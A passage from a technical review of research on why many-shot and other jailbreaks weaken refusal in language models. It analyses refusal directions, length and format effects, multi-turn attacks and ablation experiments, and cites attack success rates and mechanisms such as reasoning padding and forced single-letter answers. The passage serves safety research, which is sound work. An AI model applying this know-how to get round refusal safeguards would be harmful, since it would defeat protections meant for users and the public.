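*Learning without training* also shows that these implicit weight changes unfold like gradient descent as the model processes the prompt. However, each step corresponds to a token, and a demonstration contains many tokens. Also, any weight change can be described as a gradient step on some loss function. Chen and colleagues need that loss to be the one an attacker would use, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers, and the identity doesn't establish this.

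The approximation is meant to fill the gap. Write J for the matrix that gives the response of an activation to small changes in the weights. Chen and colleagues derive:

shift in the activation ≈ −(η/N)·J(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η is another step size. The trouble is that they define the activation under demonstrations as the activation that a fine-tuning step would produce, then calculate roughly what such a step does. The derivation is a reasonable account of a small fine-tuning step. But the claim that a prompt has the same effect enters as a definition, so the derivation can't support it.

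The formula doesn't predict the drift either. The fine-tuning equation adds up the gradients, whereas this one divides their sum by N and so averages them. Suppose that each demonstration on its own would shift the activation by 0.2 units towards the benign side. The two versions then give:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift if contributions add up | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
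| Shift if contributions are averaged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The shift grows with N only if the step size η does too. That may be true of real models, but it's an extra assumption, and the theory was supposed to explain it. It also makes the approximation less accurate, because the approximation omits terms that depend on the square of the step. With η proportional to N, the shift at 16 demonstrations is 16 times the shift at one, while the leading omitted terms are 256 times as large. The approximation would therefore be least reliable for long prompts, where the attack works best.

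Even a good first-order approximation would show only that two activations are close when the step is small. That is much weaker than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model under attack is "structurally isomorphic" to a fine-tuned one. In their limitations section, they describe the theory more modestly, as an approximation that doesn't capture every detail of the architecture.

The obvious experiment is to fine-tune copies of the model on the same 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and check whether the activations for a new request move in the same direction, and by as much, as they do under the prompt. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison, and existing evidence on ordinary tasks gives reason for doubt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a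 model trained on natural text, and found that they changed the model's output distribution in different ways. They point out that earlier support for the equivalence came from models trained specifically to learn in context, or from weights constructed by hand. LLaMa-7B is an old model without chat training, so harmful demonstrations in a modern chat model could behave differently, but those who claim an equivalence need to provide evidence for it.

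Growth with the number of demonstrations is easier to derive from the two-mode model of Zhang and colleagues, in which the demonstrations' contributions add up without any assumption about step sizes. But that model describes the probability of a harmful answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure a refusal projection.

The fine-tuning view also would not settle which of the three accounts describes what happens inside the model, because fine-tuning on harmful answers could weaken the refusal direction, teach a task or change the model's character.

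### How to measure the refusal projection

A proper measurement would first extract the refusal direction r from isolated harmful and harmless requests, without demonstrations, and test it causally, as Arditi and colleagues did. If the harmful prompts were long and the harmless ones short, the difference between their mean activations would partly represent length, and the projection onto r would change with the number of demonstrations regardless of any change in refusal.

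The researchers should also choose the layer before looking at any many-shot prompts. If they try every layer and report the one with the largest drop, they will find a drop even when the average layer shows little change. Reporting every layer is even safer, because refusal may weaken in only some layers. *HARC*, for example, takes its projections at layer 27, one of the layers where harmfulness and refusal are most separate. A drop there might not appear in earlier layers.

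The best position for measuring activations is the same template token, between the target request and the answer, in every prompt. *HARC* also measures projections during the response, using directions extracted from refused, harmful and benign answers. Those measurements could reveal a refusal signal that appears late, but the words already generated affect the activations, so a low projection in the middle of a compliant answer may be a result of compliance rather than its cause.

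Each demonstrated request is usually also followed by template tokens, where activations can be measured. Later text can't affect earlier positions, so the activations after the tenth request are the same as if the prompt had ended there, with nine demonstrations before it. One pass over a prompt with 256 demonstrations therefore gives the projection for every smaller number as well. Each point on the curve comes from a different request, so the researchers would need to shuffle the order many times to stop harder or easier requests from distorting it.

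They should then report p(n), the average of r·x over many target requests and many sets of n demonstrations, including n = 0. A raw projection has no natural unit, so it helps to compare the drop with the ordinary gap between harmful and harmless requests:

share of the gap closed = [p(0) − p(n)] / [p(0) − p(harmless)]

A value of 1 would mean that the harmful request has the same refusal projection as an isolated harmless one. It doesn't measure how much of the effect runs through the refusal direction. The projection could fall to the harmless level while something else makes the model comply, so finding out whether the drop causes compliance requires an intervention.

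An average can also hide what happens to individual prompts. If the model has two distinct modes, as Zhang and colleagues propose, each prompt's projection might jump from high to low at some point. The average would still fall smoothly as more prompts made the jump. The gradual drift of Chen and colleagues' cluster centres could arise this way, although they describe the clusters as moving too. Plotting the full distribution at each n would help distinguish sudden jumps in individual prompts from gradual change.

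Researchers also need to measure behaviour on the same prompts. One answer per prompt gives only a yes or a no, which is too coarse for log-odds. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, sampled 20 answers to each of their jailbreak prompts and calculated a non-refusal rate for each prompt. With such rates, researchers could hold the number of demonstrations fixed and check whether the model most often answers the requests with the largest drop in projection. This comparison is more informative than the overall trend, because projection and refusal could both fall as a prompt gets longer without one causing the other. Prompt length wouldn't explain a correlation between them among prompts of the same length.

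Chang and colleagues' main finding, that the random seed used in pretraining affects which jailbreaks succeed, is a reason to repeat the measurement on several models. They trained 150 small models from 25 sets of pretraining data. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for later safety training, their non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984. When the pretraining seed differed but the data stayed the same, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. These models had a billion parameters or fewer, and the tests didn't vary the number of demonstrations. But if the success of particular jailbreaks depends this much on chance in pretraining, a projection curve from one model may not hold even for another trained on the same data.

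### Projection and cosine in a toy example

Studies often report cosine similarity instead of projection, and for many-shot prompts this choice can change the conclusion. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the cosine between the final token's activation and the refusal direction at each layer as a sign of a jailbreak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also uses cosines.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), so the first coordinate is the refusal projection. A harmful request with no demonstrations gives the activation (4, 1). One many-shot prompt moves it to (1, 5), and another moves it to (4, 8).

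| Activation | Projection on r | Length | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), no demonstrations | 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 |
| (1, 5), prompt A | 1 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| (4, 8), prompt B | 4 | 8.94 | 0.45 |

Prompt A moves the activation by (−3, 4), which lowers its projection onto r by 3. The squared length of this displacement is 9 + 16 = 25, so 9/25, or 36%, of the squared displacement lies along r. This percentage doesn't measure how much of the attack's effect comes from suppressing refusal. The three units along r could explain all of the compliance if the movement in the other dimension only reflects the longer prompt, or they could explain none of it. Only an intervention can show which part of the movement caused the compliance.

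Prompt B leaves the projection at 4, but the cosine falls from 0.97 to 0.45 because the activation has grown in the other dimension. A researcher would therefore report a large loss of refusal from the cosine alone but no loss from the projection alone.

Neither would be entirely wrong. Llama and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP component, so the refusal signal a component receives depends on the cosine, apart from some learned weights. Under prompt B, the refusal signal is as large as before but makes up less of the next component's input. One could call this dilution rather than suppression. Holding the projection at its zero-demonstration value would change nothing here, because the projection is already at that value. Such an experiment would therefore miss the refusal direction's role even if dilution had caused the compliance.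 Reporting the projection, the cosine and the activation's length together would reveal the dilution.

The same example shows how a plot like Chen and colleagues' could mislead. Suppose that principal component analysis finds the axis (0.6, −0.8), on which harmful prompts have positive values and benign ones negative values. Its cosine with r is 0.6, so the two are moderately aligned. The activation starts at +1.6 on this axis, and prompt A moves it to −3.4 and prompt B to −4.0. Prompt B appears to move the request further toward the benign prompts than prompt A does, although it doesn't reduce the refusal projection at all.

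### The closest direct measurement

Arif and colleagues came closest to measuring the right quantity. In their attack, the user first gets the model to give a series of one-word answers related to a harmful request, then asks for the full answer. The model may produce these words itself, or the attacker may insert them into the conversation as if the model had produced them. In a third version, the attacker inserts the words and also writes the opening of the final answer.

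The attack works well on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 3.85% of the 520 AdvBench requests when asked plainly and 71.73% after it had produced four words itself. Arif and colleagues took the difference between the mean activations on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts as a refusal direction, then projected the model's activations onto it after one to ten words.

The plain requests had high positive projections. Projections under the attack were much lower, and they fell further as the number of words rose, eventually becoming negative. Lower projections corresponded fairly well to higher success rates. After one or two words, the version in which the model wrote the words had the lower projection and the higher success rate, but from five words onwards the version with inserted words did. Projections were lowest when the opening of the answer was also supplied, with success rates of 84% to 87%,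 and both stayed roughly constant as words were added.

The match wasn't perfect. After three words, the model-written version still had the lower refusal projection, but the version with inserted words succeeded more often. Arif and colleagues explain such exceptions with a second, "safety" direction, the difference between activations for safe answers and those for harmful ones. This explanation is partly circular because they built that direction from answers a judge had already labelled safe or harmful, including answers produced under the attack. The direction was therefore bound to have some relation to success.

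This is the best available evidence that a refusal projection falls as a conversation fills up with compliant turns. Such a conversation is a plausible stand-in for a many-shot prompt in one respect, since Zhang and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations still had a growing effect when spread across the turns of a dialogue. The attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 23.7% with one text demonstration to 47.1% with eight. But the two attacks differ a lot in other respects. The one-word turns all concern the target request and build up its content piece by piece, whereas many-shot demonstrations answer other requests.

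The comparison with plain requests has a more serious flaw. Unlike a plain request, the attack's final message only asks for more detail and contains nothing harmful on its own. Its activations would probably have a lower refusal projection even if the earlier turns had suppressed nothing. Arif and colleagues could test this by ending a harmless conversation with the same message. The trend from one word to ten is more useful because the final message stays the same throughout, which makes the result less open to this objection.

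Arif and colleagues also chose the layer where the attack and the plain request differed most, which tends to exaggerate the drop. They only measured projections, and did not use ablation or steering to check whether this direction controls refusal in the model. It probably does to some extent, because they computed it with much the same subtraction as Arditi and colleagues.

The averages probably also combine quite different conversations. For one request about terrorism, the model produced the harmful words and complied in the run with four words, but refused to produce harmful words in the other nine runs. Some of the fall in the average projection may therefore reflect how many conversations got past the first turns, rather than a gradual weakening within each conversation.

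### A few-shot prompt among other jailbreaks

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* compared 25 kinds of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models from 2023 and 2024. One of the most effective kinds gave several examples of inappropriate requests with answers and asked the model to write more in the same format. Its success rates were 92.6% on Vicuna 13B, 97.7% on Vicuna 7B, 86.6% on Qwen1.5 14B and 99.4% on MPT 7B. The prompt also said the examples would help train a classifier, so it combined demonstrations with an explicit task and an excuse for doing it.

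To measure the effect on activations, the researchers extracted a "harmfulness vector". They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then took the mean difference in activations between the two sets at the end of the instruction. Keeping the wording similar is an improvement over contrasting unrelated prompts. A refusal direction should cause refusal when added and stop it when removed. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless questions, including one about gardening communities, so it meets the first condition despite its name. The researchers didn't report whether removing it stops refusal.

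For most of the effective jailbreaks, the cosine with this vector at the end of the instruction was clearly lower than for the plain requests. But larger drops did not reliably go with higher success rates. On Vicuna 13B, a jailbreak that hid the request among poetry tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 32.7% of requests. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play jailbreak with a smaller drop succeeded on 96.9%. The drops were generally much smaller on MPT 7B, yet the few-shot prompt worked better on it than on any other model. If the refusal signal were the main thing preventing a harmful answer in every jailbreak, success rates should track the size of the drops more closely.

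The researchers also calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each kind of attack, the mean difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. For the few-shot prompt, this vector directly measures how the examples and accompanying instructions shift the model's activations. The researchers then subtracted the few-shot vector from the activations during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, most of which were other kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 7%, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Adding the few-shot vector to the activations for plain harmful requests made models answer 44% to 79% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

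The few-shot prompt therefore shifts the activations partly in a way that affects refusal and that other jailbreaks share. Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had cosines of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If the vectors shared only one component and were otherwise unrelated, that component would make up about half of each vector's squared length. It could be a shift against the refusal direction, which would explain why subtracting it restores refusal. But every jailbreak prompt also adds text and instructions to the request, so part of the overlap might reflect a more complicated prompt. The researchers did not report the cosine between the jailbreak vectors and the harmfulness vector, which would have helped to settle this.

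They also describe their evidence about harmfulness as correlational, and they warn that many-shot prompts may work quite differently from the jailbreaks they tested. The experiment could be extended with little extra work by using the same vector and token position on prompts with one, four, 16 or 64 examples, preferably without the instruction to write more of them.

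## Controls for length, harm recognition and multiple refusal directions

A fall in the refusal projection as harmful demonstrations are added would support the refusal-suppression account only if the harmful demonstrations themselves had weakened refusal. Long text might lower the projection whatever it contains. The model might also have stopped representing the request as harmful, which would leave it with less to refuse. Or it might have several refusal directions, and a fall along one could leave the others intact.

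### Length without harmful content

The clearest evidence about length comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied an attack in which the model reasons at length about something harmless before it answers a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 test requests to four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

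To find out why, they used Arditi and colleagues' method to extract a refusal direction from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Ablating the direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. When they added the direction instead, the model answered only 1% of harmless requests, down from 94%. This direction has therefore passed a causal test that Chen and colleagues' axes have not passed.

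They then gave the model a puzzle and a request, followed by 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle. They made the shorter versions by cutting the middle out of one long chain of reasoning, so the text just before the measured token should have been the same at every length. As the reasoning grew, the refusal projection at the last token fell for harmful requests, most in the late layers, but barely changed for harmless ones. A smaller test on another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a weaker trend in the same direction over 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

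A model's projection onto a causally tested refusal direction can fall a long way even when the added text is entirely harmless. If a many-shot experiment doesn't control for length, researchers could find the same fall and wrongly attribute it to the harmful demonstrations.

The result doesn't carry over directly to many-shot prompts, because the request is in a different position. In this experiment it came before the long text, so by the end the model was up to 47,000 tokens past it and in the middle of a puzzle. In a many-shot prompt the target request comes last, immediately before the point of measurement, so distance can't weaken its influence in the same way, although the demonstrations still compete with it for attention.

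Zhao and colleagues' explanation, which they call refusal dilution, is about that competition. Attention gives each earlier token t a weight that depends on its score s, a measure of how relevant the token is to the current position:

weight of t = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

Each additional token receives some attention, which leaves a smaller share for the harmful request. To test this idea, Zhao and colleagues divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the text of the puzzle prompt. This ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000.

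That is evidence that attention shifted, but not that it was diluted in the literal sense. The sum in the formula is the same for both quantities, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If extra tokens only doubled the sum, the attention on the request and on the puzzle would both halve, and the ratio would stay at 0.190. The ratio changed, so the scores themselves must have changed. The model may have attended more to the puzzle because it was solving it, which would be an effect of the subject matter and not of length. The measurements also stop at 4,000 tokens, while the projection kept falling up to 47,000.

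They also looked for the attention heads responsible, picking 60 in layers 15 to 35 whose ratio fell most consistently with length. Disabling six of these reduced the refusal projection more than disabling six random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than later ones. These heads evidently help to produce the refusal signal. Showing that their loss of attention causes the projection to fall with length would require holding their attention at its short-text level and checking whether the projection recovers.

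Zhao and colleagues propose that harmful tokens strengthen the refusal signal and harmless ones weaken it. Under this dilution account, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations should lower the projection onto the refusal direction less than harmless text of the same length, and might even raise it. If harmful demonstrations lower it more, something other than dilution must be involved.

Researchers also can't subtract a standard correction for length, because its effect varies between models. In a pilot on the reasoning model s1-32B, Zhao and colleagues saw compliance rise from 27% with almost no reasoning to 80% with extended reasoning. But on GPT-5-mini, their attack did slightly worse at high reasoning effort (68%) than at minimal effort (72%). In *When Refusals Fail*, the GPT-4.1-nano agent refused more harmful tasks as padding grew, while the Grok 4 Fast agent refused fewer. Grok 4 Fast's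 refusal rate started at about 80% and fell by 200,000 tokens to about 10% according to the abstract, or to half the initial rate according to the results section. By then it was also failing harmless tasks completely, so the lower refusal rate may reflect a general breakdown. Each model needs its own length control, with the padding placed where the demonstrations would be, because performance fell more slowly with padding before a task than after it.

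### The effect of a forced answer format

Changing a prompt's format can weaken the refusal signal with very little extra text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares two versions of the questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One version was open-ended, and the other included four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

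On open-ended questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in at least six of ten tries, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice format, the same questions had almost the same hazardous content, but the cosine was only about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

The instruction to reply with a letter seems to matter more than the options. When the prompt included the options but no such instruction, the probability that the model's first word was "I", its usual opening for a refusal, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. A sentence that only described the question as multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. However, an instruction to output only a letter would make "I" less likely even if the refusal signal were unchanged.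 The cosines are better evidence about the signal, but they compare the complete formats, so they can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the options.

In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Settling on an answer therefore appears to compete modestly with refusal in this model. The evidence for Qwen3-8B is much weaker, because its cosines were near zero in both formats and disabling the heads did not restore refusal.

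Demonstrations also impose a format, since each one shows a request followed immediately by an answer in a certain style. After dozens of them, the model may adopt that style before any refusal signal builds up. If so, harmless demonstrations in the same style should also lower the projection onto the refusal direction.

### Matched demonstrations

These results suggest the controls that a many-shot experiment needs. The target request, the number of exchanges and the total length should stay fixed, while the content of the demonstrations varies. Researchers can vary the requests and the answers separately:

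| Text before the target request | What it shares with the attack | If the projection falls as far as under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | Length | Length is enough |
| Harmless requests with answers | Length, format and a record of answering | Harmful content is unnecessary |
| Harmful requests with refusals | Length, format and harmful topics | Compliant answers are unnecessary |
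| Harmless requests with refusals | Length and format | Neither harmful topics nor compliance is needed |

Harmless demonstrations are the most important control because they match the attack in nearly everything except harm. Demonstrations that end in refusal are also informative, because they contain the same harmful requests as the attack and differ only in what the assistant does. Together, the four kinds of dialogue isolate the effect of seeing *harmful* requests answered, as opposed to seeing any requests answered. Writing p for the average refusal projection at the target request:

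specific effect = [p(harmful, refused) − p(harmful, answered)] − [p(harmless, refused) − p(harmless, answered)]

Suppose the projection onto the refusal direction is 4.0 with no demonstrations and 1.0 after 64 harmful demonstrations with answers, a raw fall of 3.0. If harmless demonstrations with answers lower it to 3.0, a fall of 1.0, then a third of the raw fall needs no harmful content. Suppose also that the projection is 4.5 after harmful requests with refusals and 4.0 after harmless requests with refusals. Answering instead of refusing then lowers it by 3.5 for harmful requests and 1.0 for harmless ones. The specific effect is the difference, 2.5. If it were close to zero, the simplest explanation would be a general shift towards answering.

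Refusals tend to be much shorter than answers, so a prompt with 64 one-line refusals would be far shorter than one with 64 answers. The control refusals should include explanations long enough to make the token counts match. Rewriting the harmful requests word by word into harmless ones, as in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, would keep the topic and phrasing close to the originals.

Experiments should also test both harmful and harmless target requests. Zhao and colleagues' result is convincing partly because the projection for harmless requests stayed the same. Suppose harmful demonstrations lowered the projection from 4 to 2 for a harmful target and from 1 to −1 for a harmless one. The gap would still be 3, which would look more like a shift common to all long prompts than a loss of the distinction that refusal depends on. Harmful demonstrations might instead raise the projection for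 a harmless target, because the surrounding text is alarming, and so close the gap.

All these comparisons should report how often the model gives harmful answers, along with the projections onto the refusal direction. Meaningless filler has produced harmful answers in some long prompts, so a filler control could lower the projection and also work as an attack. In that case, suppression of the refusal direction might well explain why the model complied, but the harmful examples would not have caused that suppression.

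### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A fall specific to harmful demonstrations could still have two causes. The model might no longer represent the request as harmful, or it might still do so but not refuse.

*HARC* measures harm recognition and refusal separately, using a harmfulness direction computed at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction computed at the template token that follows. Both are differences between mean activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so only the token position differs. In its tests, role-play (DAN) lowered only the refusal signal, and automatic rewriting (PAIR) lowered only the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming problem, lowered both, so its prompts lay close to harmless ones.

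The PAIR result shows that a high refusal projection does not guarantee refusal, which is a problem for any account that relies on the projection alone. The plotted prompts were all successful jailbreaks, so these models gave harmful answers even though the refusal signal was active when they finished processing the prompt.

The signals also changed once the model began to answer. For DAN and PAIR, the harmfulness and refusal signals were about as strong during the response as for ordinary harmful prompts, though each category was measured at the token where its signal peaked. *HARC* explains this as recognition that comes too late, after the model has committed to an answer. A many-shot experiment that measured only the end of the prompt could therefore miss recognition that returns during the response.

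For a many-shot prompt, the possible combinations would mean different things:

| Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls | The model still represents the request as harmful, but the demonstrations weaken the link to refusal |
| Falls | Falls | The demonstrations change how the model represents the request, and weaker refusal may only be a consequence |
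| Falls | Stays high | Compliance does not depend on losing the refusal signal, as with PAIR |
| Stays high | Stays high | Something later in the network, such as a task or a persona, overrides refusal |

A high harmfulness signal with a falling refusal signal best fits the refusal-suppression account. But DAN also produces this pattern, by giving the model a character to play, so the pattern would not show whether the demonstrations act on refusal directly or through a persona. If both signals fell, the account would be right that refusal had weakened, but it would not explain why the model no longer recognized the request as harmful, which is the more interesting question.

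Researchers have to choose the layer carefully to tell these patterns apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks at around layer 12, and the two separate most clearly in the late layers. But the best layers for finding a refusal direction are near that peak, so a standard refusal projection may largely be measuring harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12 for the closely related Llama-3 8B, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses layer 11.

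Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let h and r be the harmfulness and refusal directions, each of length one, with a cosine of 0.8. If the demonstrations move the activation by −5 along h and nowhere else, the refusal projection changes by −5 × 0.8 = −4. An experiment would report a large loss of refusal although only harmfulness had changed. The control is to remove the part of r that it shares with h:

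r⊥ = [r − (r·h)h] / ‖r − (r·h)h‖

Here r⊥ is (r − 0.8h)/0.6, and its projection changes by (−4 + 0.8 × 5)/0.6 = 0, as it should. If the cosine between r and h were 0.1, as it might be in a late layer, the same movement would lower the ordinary refusal projection by only 0.5. r⊥ would still need its own causal test, because the part of r that drives refusal might be exactly the part it shares with h.

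### Harmfulness over several turns

A many-shot prompt is a long dialogue, so evidence from other long dialogues may help predict which pattern will appear. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, used three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each working towards a harmful goal over up to ten turns.

Husieva and Alvarez measured how well a harmfulness direction separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation projects higher onto the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Separation improved as the conversations went on, especially in the middle and late layers. It was best when the model was given the whole conversation as separate turns, and generally worse when it was given only the latest message or the whole conversation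 packed into one message. The harmfulness directions had only a weak cosine similarity with a direction that separates successful from failed attacks, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

This is evidence of high harmfulness with weak refusal, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Later turns state the harmful goal more openly, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge, so better separation may simply reflect clearer requests. The direction that separated conversations best also came from their final turns, so it would naturally work better on late turns than on early ones. Separation also measures how conversations rank, not how strong the harmfulness signal is. If the average harmful projection fell from 5 to 3 while the harmless one fell from 4 to 0, the two groups could become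 easier to separate even though the signal had weakened. Attack failure is also an imperfect stand-in for refusal, because an attack can fail when a model gives a useless answer without refusing.

Husieva and Alvarez put the same harmful and harmless goals after a matching number of harmless filler turns, and computed a separate harmfulness direction from those prompts. This control separates the effect of a request's position in a long dialogue from the effect of what the earlier turns contain. A many-shot experiment needs the same control, and it should also measure the harmfulness signal for a harmless request that follows harmful demonstrations. If that signal is also high, it reflects the surrounding text and isn't evidence that the model recognises the target request as harmful.

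### More than one refusal direction

So far, r has been a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by gradient descent. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it and ablating it had much the same effects as for Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They then looked for whole sets of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. Each set is a cone:

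{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero}

The basis vectors b are perpendicular to each other, and every vector in the cone should control refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. The cones controlled refusal less well as dimensions were added, particularly in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, where more of the sampled directions worked poorly.

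Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the projection onto r unchanged at that point. But later layers compute their output from the altered activation, so the projection onto r can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the usual difference-in-means direction weakened a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and that ablating the perpendicular direction likewise weakened the difference-in-means direction.

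They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together raised the attack success rate further, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

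This is good evidence that refusal can depend on more than one direction. It is weaker evidence that models normally use all these directions, because an optimiser may find a vector that has an effect when added or removed but that ordinary prompts never engage. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for adversarial suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions. They found suffixes that did so, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Prompts can therefore suppress that direction, but nobody has checked whether demonstrations do.

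*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* starts from ordinary examples of refusal. Its 11 categories include hate speech and help with crime, but also incomplete questions and requests that a chatbot can't fulfil. The cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, adding any one direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests that called for refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see so close to 100%, but with weaker steering the trade-off between the two rates was also similar across directions. The directions differed most in the style of refusal they produced, such as a legal warning or a reminder that the model has no body.

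Ablation told the categories apart much better. The figures below are the share of originally refused requests that each model no longer refused:

| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category, range over 11 categories | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so these results don't refute the original finding. They suggest that one direction can control most refusals if it comes from sufficiently varied examples. The paper's analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, supports this. A core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while other features were specific to a topic or style.

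For many-shot prompts, the ablation results matter more than the steering results, because demonstrations are supposed to work by taking refusal away. Adding any of 11 vectors causes refusal, but that doesn't mean that losing one of them prevents it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives Llama-3 8B several refusal directions, so that the remaining ones can still enforce refusal after the earlier ones have been ablated. None of the prompt-based jailbreaks tested suppressed all the directions at once. This is an extreme case, since ordinary models have had no such training, but it shows how refusal could survive a large fall along one direction.

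A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and reject the refusal-suppression account too early, because the difference-in-means projection could stay flat while demonstrations weaken other directions. To avoid this, researchers can measure several causally tested directions on the same prompts, including at least one from a varied mixture of refusals. These directions overlap, so falls along them don't count as separate findings. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of −4 along one also lowers the projection onto the other by 2.

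Measuring more directions also makes it easier to find a fall by chance. In a space of d dimensions, a shift of length D has a typical component of D/√d along a random direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 20 would typically change the projection onto a random direction by about 20/64, or 0.3. A fall of 3 along the refusal direction would far exceed that. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, so random directions are too easy a comparison. Directions that separate harmless topics or writing styles would be a stricter control.

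Category-specific directions would also show whether refusal suppression can explain why demonstrations about discrimination did not elicit deceptive answers in Anil and colleagues' experiments. It could explain this if the demonstrations reduced activation only along the refusal direction for hate speech. If they reduced activation equally along the direction for deception and the model still refused to deceive, that would be evidence against the account.

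### Variation between pretraining runs

Even a carefully controlled curve might not hold for another model, because chance in pretraining affects which jailbreaks succeed. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates across their 150 small models. The same template was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for later training, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

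Large differences between attacks did not reliably carry over to models from a new pretraining run either. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from a new run, compared with 2.2% when both models came from the same run. Chang and colleagues also repeated a pretraining run from its original seed. The resulting models matched the originals only slightly better than models from a different seed did, apparently because small hardware-level differences accumulate during training.

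These findings are about which jailbreaks work, not how. Two models could be vulnerable to different jailbreaks and still stop refusing through the same mechanism. The automatic judge also counted many refusals as compliance, and a check against human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%.

Chen and colleagues, Arif and colleagues, Husieva and Alvarez, *HARC* and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* all rely partly on Llama-3.1-8B, so their agreement about that model comes from a single pretraining run and may reflect chance. Their second models help, but in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* the second model showed the effect on the refusal direction only faintly. Testing more fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B would help little, since models that share a pretraining run fail in nearly the same places. A better replication would use models from separate pretraining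 runs. The base models in Chang and colleagues' study are public and include three runs for each dataset, so researchers could compare projection curves across them, though only for prompts short enough to fit their context windows.

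## Ablating, restoring and steering directions under demonstrations

To test whether a fall in the refusal projection makes a model comply, researchers have to change the projection directly and leave the prompt alone, because even a well-controlled fall could accompany compliance without causing it. They could ablate the refusal direction at each demonstration count and see whether more demonstrations still raise compliance. They could also restore the request's projection in a long prompt to its value without demonstrations and see whether refusal returns. No one appears to have published either experiment on a many-shot prompt. The nearest evidence comes from persona questions, few-shot prompts, forced openings and roleplay.

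### What ablation and restoration would show

Both experiments set the refusal projection to a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − r·x)r

Setting c to 0 ablates the direction, and setting it to the request's projection without demonstrations restores it. For example, suppose r = (1, 0), the request's projection without demonstrations is 4, and the demonstrations have moved the activation to (1, 5). Ablation gives (0, 5) and restoration gives (4, 5).

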